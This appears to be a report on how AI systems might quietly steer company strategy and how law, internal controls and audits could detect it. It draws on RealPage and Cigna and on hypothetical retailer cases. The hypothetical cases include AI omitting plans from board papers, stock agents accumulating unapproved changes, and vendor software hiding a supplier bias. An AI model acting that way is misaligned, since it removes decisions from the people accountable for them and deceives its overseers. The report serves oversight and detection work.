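The government and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025 that included no financial penalty and needed a court's approval, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. Under the settlement, RealPage may not impede a landlord who wants to reject or override a price. Landlords who use automatic acceptance must each set its parameters themselves. With limited exceptions, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data to produce a recommendation. An outside monitor will serve for three years.

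Another term requires any limits on price increases and decreases to be symmetrical. This responds to an allegation that the software had "guardrails", rules that overrode its ordinary calculations and tended to push rents up. A landlord might study the demand forecast carefully and never notice that such a rule had changed the result.

An auditor at a single landlord would have had trouble finding the main problem, because each rent could have been within the manager's authority and reasonable for the neighborhood. The alleged harm came from competing landlords taking recommendations from the same model, which nobody could see in one landlord's records. The furniture retailer could have a similar problem if its competitors bought the same planning system and all of them left the same small towns.

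### How far the cases apply to strategy

Insurers and landlords make thousands of similar decisions, so investigators can calculate how long each decision took, how often the answer was a refusal, and how both have changed over time. The retailer's board approves only one plan every three years. Even if it has approved all of the last four, that doesn't show that it defers to AI, because boards usually approved management's plans before AI too.

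Directors also discuss a plan for an hour. No monthly scorecard tracks their speed, and no software accepts plans for them. The routine approval that critics describe at Cigna is therefore less likely at the top of a company. But a long discussion would not help in the filtered options case or the accumulated decisions case.

UnitedHealthcare's figures show that operational decisions can be close to strategic ones. The amount of nursing care an insurer will pay for is a large part of its product. While refusals of nursing stays rose, requests for home care more than quadrupled in a year. The company told the subcommittee that this growth came from business strategies unrelated to the refusals, and nothing in the minutes suggests that software chose the company's direction.

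All three tools also served aims that managers plausibly had anyway, namely lower costs for the insurers and higher rents for the landlords. This makes it hard to tell whether the software steered the managers or the managers used it to steer their staff. The evidence would be clearer if a system had moved a company in a direction its managers did not want, but none of these cases shows that.

No well-documented public case shows an AI system setting a large company's overall strategy while its leaders believed they were setting it. This absence is good evidence against widespread steering only if steering is reasonably easy to discover. Suppose it were happening at 100 large companies. If each had a 5% chance of exposure, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 would stay hidden would be about 0.6%. If each had only a 0.5% chance of exposure, it would be about 61%.

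Quiet steering by an AI system is probably hard to discover. Patients received letters refusing payment and tenants knew their rents, so both had reason to sue, and courts could then order the companies to produce records. Even so, Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before ProPublica reported on it. A shopper whose local furniture store closes has no similar claim to see the plans the board never received.

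## When delegation becomes abdication in company law

Shareholders have more power than shoppers to challenge a board, because they can sue directors who fail in their duties. Suppose the furniture retailer is a Delaware corporation, as most large US companies are, and a shareholder believes its directors have let software run the business. The shareholder could argue that the directors gave away a decision only they could make, decided with gross carelessness, or neglected to oversee the company. In the four hard cases, all three arguments would probably fail.

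### What a board may hand over

Subsection (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a company's business "under the direction of" its board, so directors can leave most of the work to other people as long as they direct it. Subsection (b) requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot hold a seat. Rules differ elsewhere. Bana and Julka (2026) report in *The rise of AI board members* that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in 2025. An AI system with a board seat is the least concerning case of quiet steering because everyone can see that it is there.

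The leading case on whether a board has delegated too much power is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications, had a contract that let him leave with years of pay if he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had surrendered their power to him. The lower court agreed that a board may not "either formally or effectively abdicate" its power to manage, but dismissed the claim because the shareholder had not shown that a payout of up to $20 million would stop a company of DSC's size from overruling its chief executive. The Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal, observing that a board does not abdicate its power merely by making a business decision that limits its later choices.

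The Delaware cases use the word "effectively" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which seems to cover a board that keeps its formal authority but loses effective control. Laster (2024), a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, reviewed decades of these cases in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late, and did not decide whether the disputed agreement was valid, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The review is still a useful guide to the older decisions.

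In one case, a board agreed to a merger in which an appraiser could raise the price shareholders would receive, and bound itself to accept the appraiser's figure. The court held that this was an improper delegation. In another, a board asked a financial adviser to recommend the share exchange ratio but kept the final choice, and the court found nothing wrong. The adviser may have had as much influence as the appraiser, but the second board could still reject the advice.

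Whether a company can end the arrangement also matters. A challenge to one company's arrangement with an outside investment manager failed, and that company could dismiss the manager at any time. A challenge went forward against a casino company that could end its management contract only with a lawyer's opinion that keeping it would breach the directors' duties.

If the retailer's directors promised in advance to sell the company at whatever price a valuation model produced, they would probably be in the same position as the board that bound itself to the appraiser. They would not be in that position if they asked for the model's advice each time, even if they always took it. Laster writes that directors can "freely decide to follow the advice" of their chief executive.

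Laster also quotes a legal scholar's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a poorly informed reviewer mostly accepts what others propose. Delaware courts ask whether the directors could have refused, so a board could pass their test and still have little effect on what the company does.

The shareholder would do no better by challenging the vendor contract. Laster found no case in which a court had struck down an ordinary commercial agreement for taking power from the board, and the retailer's supplier-ranking software in the concealed aim case comes under such an agreement. Leaving the vendor's freight network would be expensive, but only an extreme cost would support a claim. In one case that went forward, replacing a third of the board could have triggered as much as $1 billion in severance.

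Peter Kahl reads the same cases more broadly, arguing that directors may delegate operations but may not give up responsibility for the criteria a company uses to set its priorities. On that view, the concealed aim case looks more serious, because nobody at the retailer chose to favor the freight network. The principle is attractive and matches one of the conditions for decision support. However, the directors did not knowingly hand over the choice of criteria, and the decisions in Laster's review mostly concern boards that agreed to restrict themselves.

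### Business judgment and expert advice

If the directors did make the decision, a court will rarely ask whether it was a good one. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (Moore, 1984), the Delaware Supreme Court described the business judgment rule as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Anyone who challenges the decision must rebut that presumption. The rule does not protect directors who stand to gain personally. Directors must also inform themselves beforehand of "all material information reasonably available to them", but they are liable only for gross negligence. Even grossly negligent directors may owe nothing, because Delaware lets companies waive directors' damages for carelessness, and most large companies do.

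In the filtered options case, the shareholder could argue that the directors breached their duty to be informed. The eight discarded plans were reasonably available, since any director could have asked for them. But the directors discussed the three plans in front of them for most of an hour and changed the timetable, so it would be hard to call their conduct grossly negligent.

Section 141(e) also fully protects a director who relies in good faith on company records, on information from officers and employees, or on any "other person" whose expertise the director reasonably trusts and whom the company chose with care.

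Legal commentators disagree about whether an AI system can be that other person. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, says it cannot, because a system is not a person who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility. A note on JD Supra, a similar site, raises the same doubt about California's law, which protects reliance only on the kinds of people it lists. Bana and Julka report that some scholars think boards should treat AI output like an outside expert's advice. The Delaware statute's wording favors the stricter reading, although a company could try to argue that a system's stored forecasts are company records.

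The dispute may matter less than it seems, because the retailer's finance team read the AI-written paper before passing it to the board. The directors therefore relied on employees, a group the statute names, and its protection does not depend on who or what wrote the first draft. To defeat that protection, the shareholder would have to challenge the directors' good faith in relying on the team.

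Lawyers and consultants often recommend that a human expert review an AI system's output before it reaches the board. In *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026), Elani Vogel of the South African firm Loxton Forensics suggests that this reviewer should understand the model. Such a review is sensible and would catch invented figures or a faulty forecast, but it can miss omissions. The retailer's finance team checked the paper and found no errors, because the paper was accurate about the plans it included and left the others out. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) describes a related worry that if a board appoints an AI expert as a director, the other directors may defer to that person and have less reason to learn about AI themselves.

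### Should courts still defer?

*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that opaque AI systems weaken the case for the business judgment rule. Its premise is that courts defer because directors are the main authors of their decisions, even the wrong ones. Boards increasingly decide with the help of systems they neither fully understand nor seriously question, so courts can no longer take that authorship for granted. The paper concludes that deference is justified only where AI tools mediate human judgment and do not replace it, because the rule would otherwise protect "not discretion, but abdication".

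Montagnani and Passador do not want to abolish the rule or create new duties. They also doubt that paperwork will solve the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and human oversight for some systems, but they warn that a company could produce all the records without anyone exercising judgment.

The argument about authorship is persuasive, but it doesn't settle what courts should do instead. Two other common reasons for deference are that judges are not good at evaluating business plans and that a reasonable risk can look careless once it has failed. Both remain true when software writes the plan. A court could respect both by denying the presumption to directors who never engaged with a plan, while still refusing to decide whether closing forty stores was wise.

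Directors also relied on opaque analysis before AI. An oil company's directors, for example, approve drilling based on geological models they cannot check themselves, but they can question the geologist, who can usually say which sites the team rejected and why. Under Montagnani and Passador's test, the retailer's directors might pass because of their hour of discussion, or fail because they could not discuss plans they had never heard of. The test would need to specify how much of the work before the meeting counts as judgment.

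### The duty of oversight

Directors also have duties when they decide nothing. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved the settlement of a lawsuit over employees' violations of the law in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). According to McLaughlin and McGovern (2020), the judge said in that opinion that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has systems for reporting on its legal compliance and "business performance". Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard, which makes directors liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

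*Stone v. Ritter* (2006), as summarized by the law firm Morris James, sets out the two ways directors can be liable. The first is that they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". The second is that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring warnings, or "red flags". Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. This makes the claim very hard to prove, but directors take it seriously because a waiver of damages for carelessness does not cover bad faith.

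*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of the first route. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, even though the directors could say that nobody had told them. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so the board needed a way to monitor it.

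*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 14, 2026. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera predicts that the standard for such claims will stay the same but the evidence will change. Companies use AI to screen transactions, detect unusual activity and filter complaints, so a system may determine which warnings anyone sees. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, but they can ignore signs that the system is missing things. Matera's examples include a falling number of alerts, and complaints from regulators or whistleblowers about problems the system never reported.

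This is a useful extension, and it could help with role drift if someone reported that a forecasting tool had begun to write plans. It still leaves a gap, because oversight cases are mostly about breaking the law, and it is legal to leave small towns or sell less solid wood. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses tied to subprime mortgages. The court distinguished a failure to foresee business risk from a failure to stop fraud or other illegal conduct.

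### Decisions that nobody made

In the routine approval case, the retailer's board left product ranges to its managers, as it was entitled to do, and never voted on giving up solid wood furniture. According to Moore, the business judgment rule applies only when directors act, not when they have abdicated or, "absent a conscious decision", failed to act.

The directors lose the benefit of the presumption, but that does not make them liable. To hold them responsible for inaction, the shareholder would have to bring an oversight claim and prove bad faith, and nothing in the story suggests bad faith.

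Matera notes that the courts have extended oversight duties to officers within their own areas. The retailer's head of merchandising could therefore be more exposed to liability than the directors if, for example, a manager had warned that nobody was reading the analyses. Even so, a claim about a lawful range of furniture would be difficult under the Citigroup reasoning.

The result could be different if the directors themselves had approved something important without considering it. In 2003 the Delaware courts let shareholders pursue a claim that Disney's directors had "failed to exercise any business judgment" over the hiring and expensive departure of its president, Michael Ovitz. The directors won after a trial. A court would therefore hear a complaint that a board purely rubber-stamped a decision, but directors can defeat it by showing that they paid modest attention.

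The accumulated decisions case is even harder for the shareholder. The delegation is lawful because the stock agent works within limits and the retailer can switch it off at any time. No single transfer is a red flag, and the company's reporting system rules out an "utter" failure, even if none of its reports shows the total of eighteen months of small transfers.

Suppose a report in the ninth month shows that small-town stores hold 24% less stock than before. If the directors discuss it and decide to let the agent continue, they have made a conscious decision not to act, which Moore says can be a valid exercise of business judgment. Because they would then have chosen the strategy, the rule would protect them, and they would be in a better legal position than if they had not found out.

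### Britain and South Africa

British law seems to address the problem more directly, because section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may take advice and follow it, but they must still make the decision themselves. A director who signed whatever the planning system proposed would breach this duty more clearly than any Delaware rule on abdication. The duty would still be hard to apply to the filtered options case, since the retailer's directors did judge independently among the plans they saw.

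The same act defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. The definition is meant to cover people who run a company from behind the scenes. An AI system cannot be a shadow director because it is not a legal person, but the company that sells it can be. The Court of Appeal has held that advice may count as a direction even if the board is not subservient.

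But a vendor would rarely fit the definition. It usually doesn't know what its software recommends to a particular customer, so it is hard to say that it gave directions. A vendor of planning software might also try to invoke the exclusion for people whose advice directors follow only because it is given in a professional capacity. In the concealed aim case, buyers followed the supplier rankings, which the directors may never have seen. The argument that a vendor fits the definition would be stronger if it adjusted a planning system for one retailer and the board adopted its proposals year after year.

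Lawsuits are also rare. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the duty to act in the company's best interests across several common-law countries, including Britain, Ireland and Australia. It finds decisions to adopt AI "well-insulated" from challenge, because shareholders struggle to get a case to court and judges avoid second-guessing commercial decisions. In countries where the test is mainly what the director honestly believed, courts have little room to find a breach. The paper is about whether a company should adopt AI, and a board protected on that question could still have trouble defending a later decision that an AI system shaped.

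One exception it describes could matter for routine approval. If directors never considered the company's interests at all, a court applies an objective test and asks whether an honest and intelligent director could reasonably have believed that the decision would benefit the company. Directors who sign without thinking therefore lose some of the court's deference. But a well-written AI plan would often pass the test, so the directors might still escape liability.

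South Africa's King V code of corporate governance addresses AI directly. As Davison summarizes Principle 10, companies should have clear accountability for the effects of AI and subject it to human oversight and "override mechanisms" that protect the organization. The code is less binding than a statute, but it gives a board specific measures to put in place before anything goes wrong. At the retailer, an override would let someone stop the stock agent, but it would not help them decide when to do so. It also would not help with the eight missing plans, because there was no action to override.

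A South African court also considered passive directors in *Fisheries Development Corporation*, a 1980 case that Davison describes. The judge said that directors may rely on information they receive but must give it due consideration and exercise their own judgment. This duty is close to the British one and has the same weakness when the information is selective.

### Are directors safer if they do not ask?

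Delaware's oversight rules seem to give directors a reason to avoid bad news. Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets The "Duty" To Act In Good Faith* observes that red flags most easily trigger the duty to act, and that a complaint without them has a good chance of dismissal. Suppose the retailer's board commissions a review of its pricing software, and the review finds that the software uses competitors' confidential data, as the government alleged RealPage's software did. The directors now have to act. If they don't, the review will be the best evidence against them, and they could have avoided creating it by not commissioning it.

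This incentive is weaker than it first appears. Directors who find a problem and respond to it in good faith are well protected, even if the response fails. Not asking helps only those who would have ignored the answer, and even they can be liable for having no reporting system. *Marchand* suggests that this risk is greatest for whatever the company most depends on. Directors also risk liability if they hide a warning from colleagues. In the best-interests paper's example, the chair of a technology committee does not tell the board about problems that an audit found in an AI system, and the board approves a wider rollout. A court could find that the chair had not acted in good faith.

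When a change of strategy is lawful, directors mostly have an incentive to find out about it. Learning that the retailer is leaving small towns creates little risk for them, and deciding what to do about it gives them the protection of the business judgment rule. If they fail to ask, it is more likely because nobody thought of the question or because answering it would take a lot of work than because they feared liability.

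The more serious weakness is that the law requires so little of a reporting system. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* says that when there are no red flags, courts look at what directors did to ensure that "a reasonable information and reporting system exists". The retailer could probably meet that standard with a quarterly page listing its AI systems' accuracy, running costs and security incidents. All four hard cases could continue for years without changing any of those figures.

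## Internal controls and the financial audit

A quarterly page of figures may be enough for a Delaware court, but large companies have many other controls. Every year, managers of US listed companies must by law assess the controls that protect the accounts, and an outside auditor often has to check their work. Could the same controls show that an AI system is setting strategy?

### The COSO framework

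Most US companies build their controls on a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives.

The current version dates from 2013 and has five components. At the furniture retailer, they might look like this:

- The control environment is the structure of authority and the attitude of the people at the top. For example, only the head of property may sign a lease, and the chief executive respects that rule.
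- Risk assessment means working out what could stop the company from meeting its objectives, such as the failure of its main sofa supplier.
- Control activities are the checks themselves, such as a second signature on large payments.
- Information and communication means getting the right facts to the right people, so that buyers hear about late deliveries before they reorder.
- Monitoring activities test whether the other controls still work. An internal auditor might pull fifty payments and look for the second signature.

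All five components take the company's objectives as given. A control over purchasing can show that the buyers followed the plan, but not that the directors would have chosen that plan if they had seen the alternatives.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

The U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Under section 302, the chief executive and the head of finance must certify in every annual and quarterly report that they are responsible for internal controls and evaluated them within the previous 90 days. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and any fraud by managers or by other employees with a significant role in them.

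One part of the certification could apply to quiet steering. The two officers must have designed the controls so that other people in the company make material information known to them. If an AI system summarizes the store reports that the head of finance reads, it is part of how that information reaches the officers, and a gap in its summaries is a weakness in the control. But the certification is about what investors need to know, so a slow withdrawal from small towns would count only once it was large enough to matter to them.

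Section 404 covers only financial reporting. Management must state each year whether the company's controls over that reporting are effective, and the company's auditor must report on that assessment, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies. Smaller companies do not need the auditor's report.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from the auditor's report on internal controls. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that about 60% of the companies that now need the report would no longer need one. The law professor George Georgiev, who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates in a comment letter that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed would be exempt by default, including those already exempt (Georgiev, 2026).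 The largest companies would still need the auditor's report. Managers would still have to maintain the controls and tell investors how well they work, as Bloomberg Law reported in *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026).

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO released guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to treat the guidance as an addition to the 2013 framework and "not as a prescriptive rulebook". The guidance starts from the premise that a generative model's output can sound confident and still be wrong, so a company should treat it as a claim that needs evidence (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*).

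Emett and colleagues sort the uses of generative AI into eight capability types and suggest controls for each.

| Capability type | Possible use at the retailer | One suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading discount terms in supplier contracts | A person reviews items the system is unsure about |
| Data transformation and integration | Combining store and online sales | Staff reconcile the data before and after |
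| Transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to orders | Several people approve any change to the settings |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous tasks | Moving stock between stores | Staff simulate a change before it goes live |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight | Drafting the three-year plan | Reviewers record disagreement |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Flagging unusual losses at a store | Two people approve changes to the detection rules |
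| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condensing market research | Staff check that the sources are complete and current |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answering a planner's questions | The company logs prompts and outputs |

Some controls apply to every type. Each system should have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls and has the authority to change it. The company should write down what each system is for, who may use it and which uses are unacceptable. At the retailer, somebody would then have to explain why a tool approved for forecasting was writing board papers.

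Emett and colleagues recommend logging the prompts, outputs, standing instructions, model version and settings for AI uses with a significant impact. An auditor needs these records to rerun the store plan. If the retailer also logs drafts, it has a copy of the eight plans the directors never saw.

Another control is to have different people configure a system and review its output. The head of online sales would then be unable to both change the planning system's instructions and approve the resulting plan. This protects against an insider, but not against instructions the vendor writes.

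For forecasts and judgments, reviewers should document contrary information, such as their reasons for disagreeing with the system. A director would learn a lot from reading those notes, but they exist only if somebody disagreed, so a range manager who approves a recommendation within a minute leaves none.

Comparing forecasts with results is more objective for something like next month's sofa sales, but it can mislead when the company acts on the forecast. Suppose the planning system predicts that sales in small towns will fall by 20%, so the retailer sends those stores 20% less stock, and sales fall by 20%. The forecast looks perfect, but the retailer may have caused the fall by cutting stock. To find out, it would have to keep a few small-town stores fully stocked and compare their sales with the rest.

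Emett and colleagues also suggest measuring the percentage of decisions that carry a reviewer's sign-off. In the routine approval case that figure is 100%, the best possible score. Both they and Deloitte recommend tracking the share of outputs that people override, which is more useful, especially over several years. If range managers overrode 30% of recommendations two years ago and override 6% now, but the forecasts are no more accurate, the managers have probably stopped reading the analysis.

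### When does a company rely on AI?

The most useful idea in the guidance may be its side-panel definition of reliance, which occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works.

A company relies on AI if, for example, a system matches entries in the accounts to supporting documents and a manager approves them using only the system's output. It does not rely on AI if the system suggests matches but the person responsible redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review. A company that relies on AI has to document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked.

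A person signs in both examples, so the test depends on what that person did before signing. The definition may still change, since KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* describes AI reliance as an emerging topic. The definition also covers only financial reporting, which leaves open whether a board could use the same test for strategy.

For strategic decisions, a similar test might be whether anyone worked out an answer without the system's output before the company approved the decision. By that test, the retailer relied on AI when it decided to close forty stores, because its finance team checked the paper for errors but drew up no plans of its own.

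An auditor can check whether an invoice matches an order, but a strategic decision has no single correct answer to check against. If one planner proposes closing forty stores and another proposes closing fifteen based on the same sales data, neither has necessarily made a mistake. Redoing a strategic decision therefore cannot show that the AI system was wrong, but it can show that the system affected the decision, which is what the board wants to know.

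A firm can measure the influence rate for repeated decisions by redoing a sample of them without the system's recommendations. Suppose managers decide on 20 of the 100 product ranges before they see the recommendations, and 7 of their decisions differ from the ones the retailer would have made with the system's help. That suggests an influence rate of 35%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. Taking a different 20 ranges each quarter would narrow this to roughly 25% to 46% after a year. The retailer would also need to know how often two managers disagree when neither has seen a recommendation, because some of the 35% would be ordinary disagreement between people.

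A three-year plan comes up too rarely for sampling, so a team would have to redo the work for each plan. The team would have to start from the sales data and draft its own options before seeing the system's, because comparing the system's three plans again would show only which of them was best. This might take two analysts a few weeks every three years, which would cost little compared with closing forty stores.

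A firm could instead give the data to a second model, which would be cheaper. Emett and colleagues list comparison across independent models as one way to validate output, and the second model might well suggest turning the stores into showrooms. But two models trained on similar text may overlook the same option, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and an analyst who knows the stores.

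### Small changes that add up

Suppose the retailer has a separate pricing system that may change any price by up to 1% without approval. It raises the price of sofas by 0.2% a week. Each change is a fifth of the limit, so an auditor who tested all of the year's 52 changes would find that the control worked every time. But by the end of the year, the price is 1.002⁵² = 1.109 times what it was, an increase of about 11% that nobody approved.

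The retailer could require several people to approve any change to the 1% limit, as Emett and colleagues recommend for automatic posting in the accounts. That would stop the limit from gradually rising, but the pricing system never needed a higher one.

A cumulative control would catch the increase. It compares the current price with the last price a person approved and stops the system when the gap passes a set limit. With a limit of 3%, it would stop the system in the fifteenth week.

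If the retailer limited the total change over any four weeks to 1%, the pricing system would pass, because four of its weekly increases come to 0.8%. A 3% limit would also miss the increases if the starting price reset automatically every quarter, since thirteen of them come to 2.6%. The starting price should therefore be reset only by a person who has seen the total change.

The retailer also has to choose which prices to add up. Suppose the system raises prices in small towns by 0.2% a week and cuts them in cities by 0.2% a week. If sales are evenly divided between the two, the average price after a year is only about 0.5% higher, and a control on the average would show nothing. But small-town customers would then be paying 23% more than city customers for the same sofa. The retailer would notice this only if somebody had decided beforehand to track the difference between town and city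 prices.

Watching every price separately would not solve the problem. If prices in 100 product ranges all rose at this rate, a 3% limit on each range would produce about 300 alerts a year. Many would have an innocent explanation, such as a higher price for timber, and managers may start to approve them routinely. Tracking a few totals that reflect the company's strategy, such as prices and stock by type of town, would probably work better.

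### When a system's role changes

Role drift is hard for controls to catch because the retailer can follow every procedure and still miss it. Erpenbach argues this in *Board Oversight of AI*, a short article published in July 2026 on an Oxford University law faculty blog. For example, a tool for summarizing documents might begin to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks, while its entry on the risk register stays the same.

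Erpenbach proposes that companies add a "functional continuity review" to their existing controls, a periodic check that a system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and is subject to the same duty as when the company approved it. Boards would treat major model updates, changes of vendor and new connections to other software as reasons to reopen an approval. They would also ask what the system does now and who relies on it, and record each time whether its role still matches the approval.

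The article argues for the idea but reports no trial of it. The periodic part of the review is the most important because role drift can happen without a triggering event. At the retailer, the planners asked the planning system to do a little more every few months, and there was no update or new vendor that would have reopened the approval.

The reviewers would first need an approval specific enough to compare with how the system is used. An approval that reads "forecasts monthly demand for the finance team" would exclude work on a board paper, whereas "supports planning" would allow almost anything. The reviewers would then need the system's access logs, to see who uses it and for what, and the documents that contain its text, along with override rates and review times from before and after the suspected change.

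Interviews would help, but under *AS 2201* (2007), the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, they never suffice on their own to show that a control works. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies, ranks four kinds of test in the standard by how much evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. A board that asks the chief executive whether people still make the decisions is therefore using the weakest test.

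The same standard describes walkthroughs, which would suit the review well. In a walkthrough, an auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them along the way. A reviewer could trace a decision in a similar way, starting from the minutes that record the vote to close forty stores and working back through the board paper and its drafts to the first document that mentions closing them. If that document is a planning system's output that nobody had requested, the board will know that the idea came from the system.

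### What the financial auditor examines

An external auditor would rarely check whether an AI system is quietly steering a firm's decisions, because the auditor's job is narrower. In an audit of controls, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance about whether the company has any material weaknesses at year-end. A material weakness is a deficiency in controls, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. The auditor must examine how top management and the audit committee behave, how the company closes its books, and which controls protect the important accounts.

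The auditor does not have to test controls whose failure could not lead to a material error in the accounts, or search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. The retailer's pricing system passes the audit easily, because revenue is correct if each customer paid the invoiced price and the accounts record the sale at that price. An auditor might ask why sofa prices rose 11%, but would mainly want to confirm that the increase was real.

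Auditors must consider whether several small deficiencies add up to a material weakness, so the profession already accepts the principle of checking cumulative effects. But it applies that principle to deficiencies, and 52 price changes that were each permitted would not count as deficiencies.

An AI system falls within the scope of the audit when its output supports a number in the accounts. If the retailer used the planning system's forecasts to value its small-town stores, the auditor would have reason to examine those forecasts and ask who had checked them. The auditor might then discover that nobody in finance had prepared an independent forecast. That finding would concern the value of the stores, but an alert audit committee could ask whether the plan to close them also lacked an independent forecast.

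One assumption in the standard also fits generative AI poorly. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to be less risky than one that depends on a person, provided the company's general controls over its technology are effective. That is reasonable for software that makes the same calculation every time, but a generative model can give different answers to the same question, and its vendor can replace it. The auditor therefore has less reason to assume a control that worked in March still works in December.

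Britain's rules cover more of the company but require less outside checking. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards must declare in the annual report whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date and describe any that were not. *Mythbuster* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council, which writes the code, explains that this applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, so the first full-year declarations will mostly appear in 2027. The declarations cover operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so a British retailer could include the limits on its stock agent.

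The board decides which controls are material, because the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* doesn't define the term. The accounting firm RSM reports in *Internal controls requirements of the UK Corporate Governance Code* that the FRC's examples of material controls include those over new technologies such as AI. But a board that has never thought of its stock agent as strategic would probably not count the controls over it as material.

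The external auditor doesn't have to test the controls behind the declaration, only to read it and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything learned during the audit. Shareholders therefore depend on the board's own description, and past descriptions have often lacked detail. In a November 2025 review cited in Forvis Mazars' *Provision 29*, the FRC found that only 40% of companies gave meaningful detail about what their review of controls covered or who conducted it.

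### Internal controls in the four hard cases

In the routine approval case, the retailer already has most of the evidence. Its logs record how quickly managers approve recommendations, how rarely they override them and whether they open the analysis. These records can show that nobody is examining the recommendations, but the retailer can only learn how many decisions the system changed by having managers make a sample of them without seeing its recommendations. Auditors running an ordinary test of controls would confirm that every decision was signed, but not check whether anyone had examined the recommendation.

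The filtered options case would probably pass every ordinary control too, because the paper was accurate and the right people approved it. A walkthrough of the decision would uncover the eleven drafts, if the retailer had kept them, and the template that had room for three. But a model can also leave out an option without writing it down, which leaves no draft to find. Only someone who drew up plans independently would then notice the omission.

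Internal controls are most effective in the accumulated decisions case. If the retailer had set the stock agent to halt whenever a group of stores had 10% less stock than in the last plan a person approved, it would have halted in the fourth month, when small-town stock was down about 11%. Without that control, the agent ran for eighteen months and small-town stock fell by 42%. The control is cheap and doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent works, but it only works if the retailer grouped its stores by town size before the stock began to fall.

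The concealed aim case is harder because the bias is in software that the vendor controls. Naming an owner at the retailer and separating duties among its staff would not remove it. The buyers could recalculate a sample of supplier scores from prices and delivery records, as in COSO's example of a company that does not rely on AI. Each difference would be small enough to look like rounding or judgment, but together the differences could show a clear pattern. Suppose the software's ranking differs from the buyers' in 20 comparisons between a supplier inside the freight network and one outside it, and favors the supplier inside in 17. If the differences were equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would favor the network in only about one in 780 such samples. But the buyers would have to know which suppliers belonged to the network to count the differences this way, and the network never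 appears in the software's explanations.

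## Board minutes and board papers

Internal controls check how a company carries out its decisions. An outsider who wants to learn why the board made a decision has to rely mostly on the meeting minutes and the papers the directors received beforehand.

Minutes usually list who attended, which papers the directors had and what they decided, with a sentence or two to show that they discussed it. They rarely include the questions, the arguments or the time spent on each item. The furniture retailer's entry on its three-year plan might record only that the board reviewed the paper on stores, considered three options, discussed the timetable and approved the second option.

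Company lawyers commonly advise keeping minutes brief because anything in them can become evidence. A director's joke about abandoning small towns would look bad in a lawsuit, and directors may speak less freely if they expect their words to be recorded. But a court can also draw conclusions from what the minutes leave out.

### When silence is evidence

In the Blue Bell ice cream case, the shareholder obtained the board's minutes before suing. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, compared them with what managers knew at the time. Blue Bell had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. The minutes for January, February and March don't mention them. The April minutes record that the directors briefly discussed two plants and heard about "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator. The September minutes record that a sanitation audit "went well". The directors first discussed listeria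 in February 2015, two days after the company began a recall.
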